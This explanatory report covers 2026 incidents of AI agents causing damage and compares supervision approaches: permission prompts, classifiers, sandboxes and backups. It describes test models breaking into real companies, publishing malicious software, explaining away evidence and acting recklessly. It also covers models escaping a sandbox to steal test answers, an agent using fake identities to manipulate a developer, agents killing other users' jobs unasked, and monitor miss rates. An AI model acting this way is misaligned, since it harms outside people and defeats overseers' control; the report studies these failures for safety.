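The largest of these deletions is also the least certain. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation from September 2026 that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The source is a Reddit post that is no longer online. Cross adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, and blames a directory junction, a Windows folder that links to another folder. A command that clears a copy can follow such a link and delete the originals. In that case, the agent may have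 been trying to obey the instruction but misjudged which files belonged to the copy.

If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so a person who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 4,700. But a single post, since deleted, is weak evidence, particularly about the cause, and it is unclear how much the developer recovered.

### The missing television season

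In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The premiere was five weeks away, and there was reportedly no backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

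The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the season and a backup had failed, with no AI involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, though the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named official supports its account, while the allegation rests on anonymous sources. On the current evidence, this wasn't an agent incident. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claim as disputed from the start, but many headlines didn't mention the dispute.

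### Security tests that reached real companies

The most thoroughly investigated incidents happened during Anthropic's safety testing. Before releasing a model, Anthropic has it attempt hacking exercises to find out how dangerous it could be. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a target machine. Anthropic runs the models without the usual safeguards against misuse to measure what they can do.

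In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes them. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had found among runs that its first search missed. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments in all four cases. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

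| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | It had accidentally made the target unreachable | Entered an outside party's systems, changed settings and read personal information | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and deleted a user's account | It lost access |
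| Internal research model | The target had shut down automatically | Entered an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the target through a public software repository | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

The repository removed the malicious package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them, so the damage was smaller than it would have been on 15 ordinary systems. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

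Two of the models had no good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise once its target was gone, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and seven more attempts also failed. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could quit without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding its target down.

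### Discounted evidence and recklessness

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had misunderstood their situation because their instructions were wrong. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Mythos 5's reasoning during the run appears biased, because fresh copies of the model reached different conclusions from the same material. Anthropic showed each tool result separately to these copies, which judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. It took signs of the real internet as proof of a very elaborate simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it decided they were actors in the exercise.

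The research model did better because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. But it labelled only 31 percent of the evidence from that period as real, while a fresh copy that judged each piece separately labelled 66 percent as real. It was partly luck that the model stopped when it recognised a real company. In replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

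A false belief doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, the model said that the target might be real, but it still went ahead roughly 45 percent of the time, about as often as before. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to continue with a task even when it could cause harm. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

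Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In its reasoning, it correctly described the company as real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and hardly ever questioned whether it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

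However, instructions lost much of their effect within a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came last in its context, but only 40 percent of the time if three of its own turns followed. The reminder was still in the context, so the drop wasn't due to compaction, which caused the loss that Chen measured. It seems more likely that the model was continuing the pattern of its earlier behaviour, a tendency that Arike and colleagues suspected.

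These conclusions come from a company examining its own product, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. The replays are also limited because each starts from a history in which the model has already misbehaved. Anthropic created much of the confusion itself, and it now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the sandbox turns out to allow internet access, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false, and the model may try to reconcile it with what it finds.

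Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, but it suspects that tasks which rewarded cheating contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 task environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far. This experiment is better evidence than Vaid's that cheating learned in training can spread to much more serious behaviour, though it doesn't show that this happened to Mythos 5.

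In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

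### Similar incidents at other companies

Meta and Google were affected as well as Anthropic. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a security test and breached another company's systems. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

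In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search, two OpenAI models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, rather than through an internet connection that had been left open. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to retrieve the answers to a test. TechTarget also describes a Chinese model, Kimi K3, that used an unintended connection to look up answers. Both incidents were security failures and examples of reward hacking.

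The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test. The model created fake online identities and used them to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Either an isolated sandbox or a clear limit on what the model could do online would have prevented this.

### Four steps to lasting damage

In most of these cases, the agent has more access than its task requires, is wrong about its situation, and takes an action that is hard to undo and that nothing checks first.

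People often don't know that an agent's access is too broad. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete a database. Each agent's mistake, on the other hand, was different. The PocketOS agent was wrong about what a deletion would affect, Opus 4.7 about what it was allowed to attack, and Mythos 5, at least according to its stated reasoning, about whether anything it touched was real. It would be hard to train a model out of every such mistake. (The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email probably had a rule missing from its context instead.)

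Whether an action can be undone depends largely on the system around the agent. In April, Railway let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it by clicking a button on its website, but the same deletion was permanent if a program requested it. Baude's notes survived because Dropbox kept copies, not because of anything the agent did. Backups don't help with some harms, such as the copying of a company's user data, which nobody can reverse.

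Suppose a programmer asks a hotel company's agent to empty the test database, and the agent finds a password that also opens the live one. If it mixes up the two, the hotel loses its bookings. A password that works only on the test database, a program that checks the database's name, or a person who has to approve the deletion would prevent this. If the data took two days to disappear, the hotel could recover it. Any one of these safeguards, if it works, protects the bookings even when the agent makes a mistake.

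People make the same kind of mistake. According to TV4, a person deleted the lost season's files and the backup failed. A better backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent had deleted the files.

### What incident counts leave out

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The number depends on what counts as damage and how carefully somebody checked each report. Cyera also sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

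Even a perfect count of cases wouldn't be enough to tell how risky agents are, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong, and people don't post about those. The rate would be one case in about 5,300 runs if the 188 cases came from a million runs, but one in about 5.3 million if they came from a billion. The actual count also misses accidents that companies keep quiet about and intrusions that nobody notices.

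Reported cases are also a poor way to compare products. Claude models were involved in all five agent deletions described here, but this could reflect how many people use them for such work, or how interested journalists already were in them. The reports also don't show whether agents delete important files more often than people doing the same jobs.

Calculating how often agents cause harm requires a record of every run, which companies have for their own tests. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. But the models in those runs had instructions to break into something and lacked their usual safeguards, so the figure is of little use for estimating how often an agent that sorts files or answers email would cause harm. Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of runs with internet access,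 including the January incident. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

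## Permissions, supervision and how much autonomy to give

The simplest way to prevent a mistake like the PocketOS deletion is to have a person approve everything an agent does. Claude Code originally worked much like this, asking by default for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this stopped people from starting a large task and walking away.

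### Three hundred approvals

Approving every request is bearable in short jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has around four user prompts, each followed by about ten actions. If half of those actions need approval, the user answers about 20 requests per session.

The hotel company's agent takes 500 steps to work through its broken tests. Suppose 300 of them change a file or run a command, and each of those needs a programmer's approval. At 15 seconds per request, the programmer spends an hour and a quarter reviewing them. The agent also has to wait for each answer, so if the programmer is busy with other work and takes two minutes on average to respond, the run takes ten hours longer.

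The 300 approvals wouldn't make the run safe either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers who didn't know which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with real projects. But Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but such a high rate suggests that many people don't read them.

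In the same report, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or set it to stop requiring approval for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Limiting the damage in advance

Other safeguards rely less on people. Most of the incidents combined excess access, a mistaken belief, and an unchecked action that was hard to undo, and each of these safeguards removes a different one of those factors.

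Narrow credentials, such as a password for only the test database, keep an agent from having more access than its task needs. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness built on this principle, known as least privilege, but claim no formal guarantee of safety. Narrow credentials take time to set up and can interrupt work. For example, an agent fixing a booking fault may trace the cause to a billing system it can't open. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), missing credentials or access accounted for 12 percent of the times Claude Code stopped by itself. Someone in a hurry will be tempted to give the agent a password with broader access.

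A sandbox still confines an agent that finds a password it shouldn't have. But an agent without internet access can't look up documentation, and testing it that way may be unrealistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed internet access to make its tests more realistic, but it paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents used that access against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations.

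Backups and undo periods make an agent's actions easier to reverse. They have to be kept where the agent can't alter or delete them, and they take up storage. An undo period also keeps data after someone has asked for it to be deleted, which is awkward when a guest wants personal details removed. Backups can't reverse a leak, so actions that send information out need to be checked beforehand.

### Checking an action first

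A person can do this check well if there are few enough requests. In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, about four of the hotel's 500 steps would be irreversible, and a programmer has time to read that many requests properly. People seem to pay more attention when a request is worth thinking about. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, though many of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger.

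Choosing which actions need approval is difficult. The PocketOS agent thought its deletion would affect only a test system, so a rule to ask before anything serious might not have stopped it. It's safer for the harness to require approval for every deletion of a storage volume, however harmless the agent thinks it is. Jin and colleagues also recommend that irreversible actions "fail closed", meaning that the action doesn't run if the check itself breaks down.

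A second model can check the remaining actions, as in Anthropic's auto mode. A classifier reads each tool call before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can then try a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns to manual approval.

Auto mode blocked 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers. It caught 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the rate to only 89.6 percent. This result applies to tired or inattentive reviewers, and a person who saw only a few difficult cases might add much more.

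Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constant permission requests, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. If an agent attempted ten such commands and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one running would be 69 percent. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12 percent of deliberately hard synthetic attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7 percent afterwards.

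Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents run longer without interruption. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

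Automatic review uses extra tokens and sometimes blocks legitimate work. It also works only if dangerous behaviour can be detected. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Stopping to ask, and being stopped

An agent can correct a false belief by asking. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Of these stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

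Questions take up the user's time, and an agent that asks constantly brings back the problem of the 300 approvals. An agent also has to notice that it's unsure before it can ask. The PocketOS agent guessed, and Claude Mythos 5 found reasons to dismiss the evidence that it was attacking real systems. So questions help most when instructions are ambiguous, and much less when the agent is confidently wrong.

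Interruption is the last control, used once the action has begun. It works well against slow failures, such as an agent that has spent twenty minutes rewriting the wrong module. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose data was gone in nine seconds. Summer Yue's messages didn't stop her agent, so a stop command has to act on the harness rather than rely on the model to obey. Interruption also requires somebody to be watching. A sudden stop can leave a job half done, with some guests refunded and others not.

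### What people actually do

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, is still the best public evidence on how closely people supervise agents. It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which covers many kinds of agent but only one action at a time. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but nearly all the work is programming. Claude classified the records, for example by estimating how risky an action was and whether a person was involved.

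| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with under 50 sessions | about 20% |
| The same, users with 750 sessions | over 40% |
| Turns interrupted by new users | 5% |
| Turns interrupted by experienced users | about 9% |
| Sampled tool calls with some human involvement | 73% |
| Sampled tool calls that seem irreversible | 0.8% |

A turn here is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops. Anthropic interprets the first four rows as a change in how users supervise the agent. On this reading, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

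That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise as closely, because their turns may contain more actions. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each and novices' to about 5, though "expert" there meant knowledge of the subject, not practice with the tool. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a new user's, interrupting 9 percent of them means slightly fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5 percent of the new user's. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those who liked the results, so some may have been more trusting from the start.

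The 73 percent is an upper limit, since Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share with human involvement fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Irreversible calls are a small share of the sample, but there are about 8,000 of them. Some of these may have been tests, because Anthropic often couldn't tell a simulated payment from a real one. Customers may also have had people reviewing an agent's work in ways Anthropic couldn't see.

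Later data make the February picture look dated. The tester experiment suggests that a person's involvement is often just a click. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscribers to Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. Many new users therefore no longer start by approving each action. Users have kept more control over what to do than over how to do it, making about 70 percent of planning decisions and 20 percent of execution decisions in sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

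### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Supervision gets harder when several agents share a job, because each can leave the checking to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

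Nobody could meet both targets. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. The experiment therefore measured which target the agents gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from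 a test of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams ran the finished software on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from experiments on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted statistically for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task. They explained much less in the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

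Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either, nor did requiring all concerns to go to the manager. The best remedy was to have the manager set out the safety requirements in a document and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and able to change any file in it. With nearly every model, this brought the teams' results close to the single agent's. An agent that sees a problem evidently needs both the responsibility for fixing it and the power to do so.

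All the models were Anthropic's. The study treats a single agent's choice as correct, which is reasonable for comparing teams with individuals. But software that catches more sepsis also tends to treat more healthy patients, and the experiment can't determine the best balance between the two.

In those teams, every agent worked towards the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these groups with a single coordinator acting for everyone. The table shows results for groups whose agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third gives the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without leaving another patient stranded.

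| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for releasing software | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so scoring agents only on group success would reward it.

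In a fourth setting, agents assembled a group food order or booking in which one user had a special request. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placed the order before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with Opus 5. In a plain rerun, the agents honoured the request 46 percent of the time. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely changed the rate, to 47 percent, but having the software block orders until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73 percent.

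A lead did help with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's score. So separate agents don't have to do worse, but whoever runs a shared system has to find the cause of a problem before choosing a remedy. Handing everything to a coordinator is often impossible, because people may not want one agent to read everybody's requests, and agents from different companies may meet without anyone in charge of them all.

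### How much autonomy to allow

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the levels above, the model chooses between paths, then calls tools, then decides whether to take another action. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Each step up moves more control from people to the system, and the model's errors can compound as it takes more actions unchecked. An agent that can run any code it writes might also override human controls. The paper accepts that autonomy has benefits, such as more help for disabled users, but concludes that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

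Their case rests on a review of products and research, sorted by the values at stake. It doesn't measure how often harm occurs. What their position rules out also depends on how full autonomy is defined. On the five-level scale, the hotel's coding agent is fully autonomous because it writes and runs code. But elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent confined to a sandbox would not qualify. Under that definition, their position allows most of today's agents and rules out those with no constraints outside the model. The incidents of 2026 strengthen their position, because OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox with defined limits.

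Anthropic defends a different standard, arguing that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and advises governments not to require approval of every action. The evidence on approvals supports that advice. It is less certain that people can intervene, because they need to notice a problem and have time to act, and agents can do damage faster than anyone can read. The standard therefore depends on undo periods and automatic checks that give people time to respond. Anthropic also sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules.

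The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Both want people to keep some control, but they differ over how much is enough. Mitchell and colleagues would question whether someone who could intervene but has stopped watching is still in control.

A third position focuses on the organisation around the agent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. The idea goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI with electricity and the internet. In the newer piece, they criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to preserve institutions exactly as they are. They think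 slowing down can give institutions time, but that institutions should use it to reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and treat making models safe as only one part of the answer. For the hotel, that would mean preparing for wrong refunds as well as trying to make its agent reliable.

Anthropic's February data partly support them. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, although the model METR tested at the time could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. People were using much less autonomy than the models could handle, though the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. Yet individuals can hand over control long before their employer changes anything. By June, half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five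 percentage points every five weeks. Slow organisations may delay the benefits of agents without delaying all of the risks, because their staff can adopt an agent in an afternoon.

### What governments ask for

Singapore published guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps: assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and train users. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records that it was revised in May.

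The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising person or agent, so that an organisation can trace who is answerable for the agent's actions. It also recommends that organisations divide responsibility clearly among their decision-makers, product teams and security staff, and write this division into contracts with suppliers. This is close to what worked in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, at least if the responsible person also has the power to stop the agent.

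In its voluntary 2023 framework for AI in general, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to define how people will oversee a system and to be able to shut it down.

Singapore's guidance also asks for checkpoints where a person must approve an action, and for regular audits and real-time monitoring because people tend to trust automated systems too much. Even with checkpoints, staff may approve every request. A company could check for this by copying the tester experiment and occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that any attentive person would refuse.
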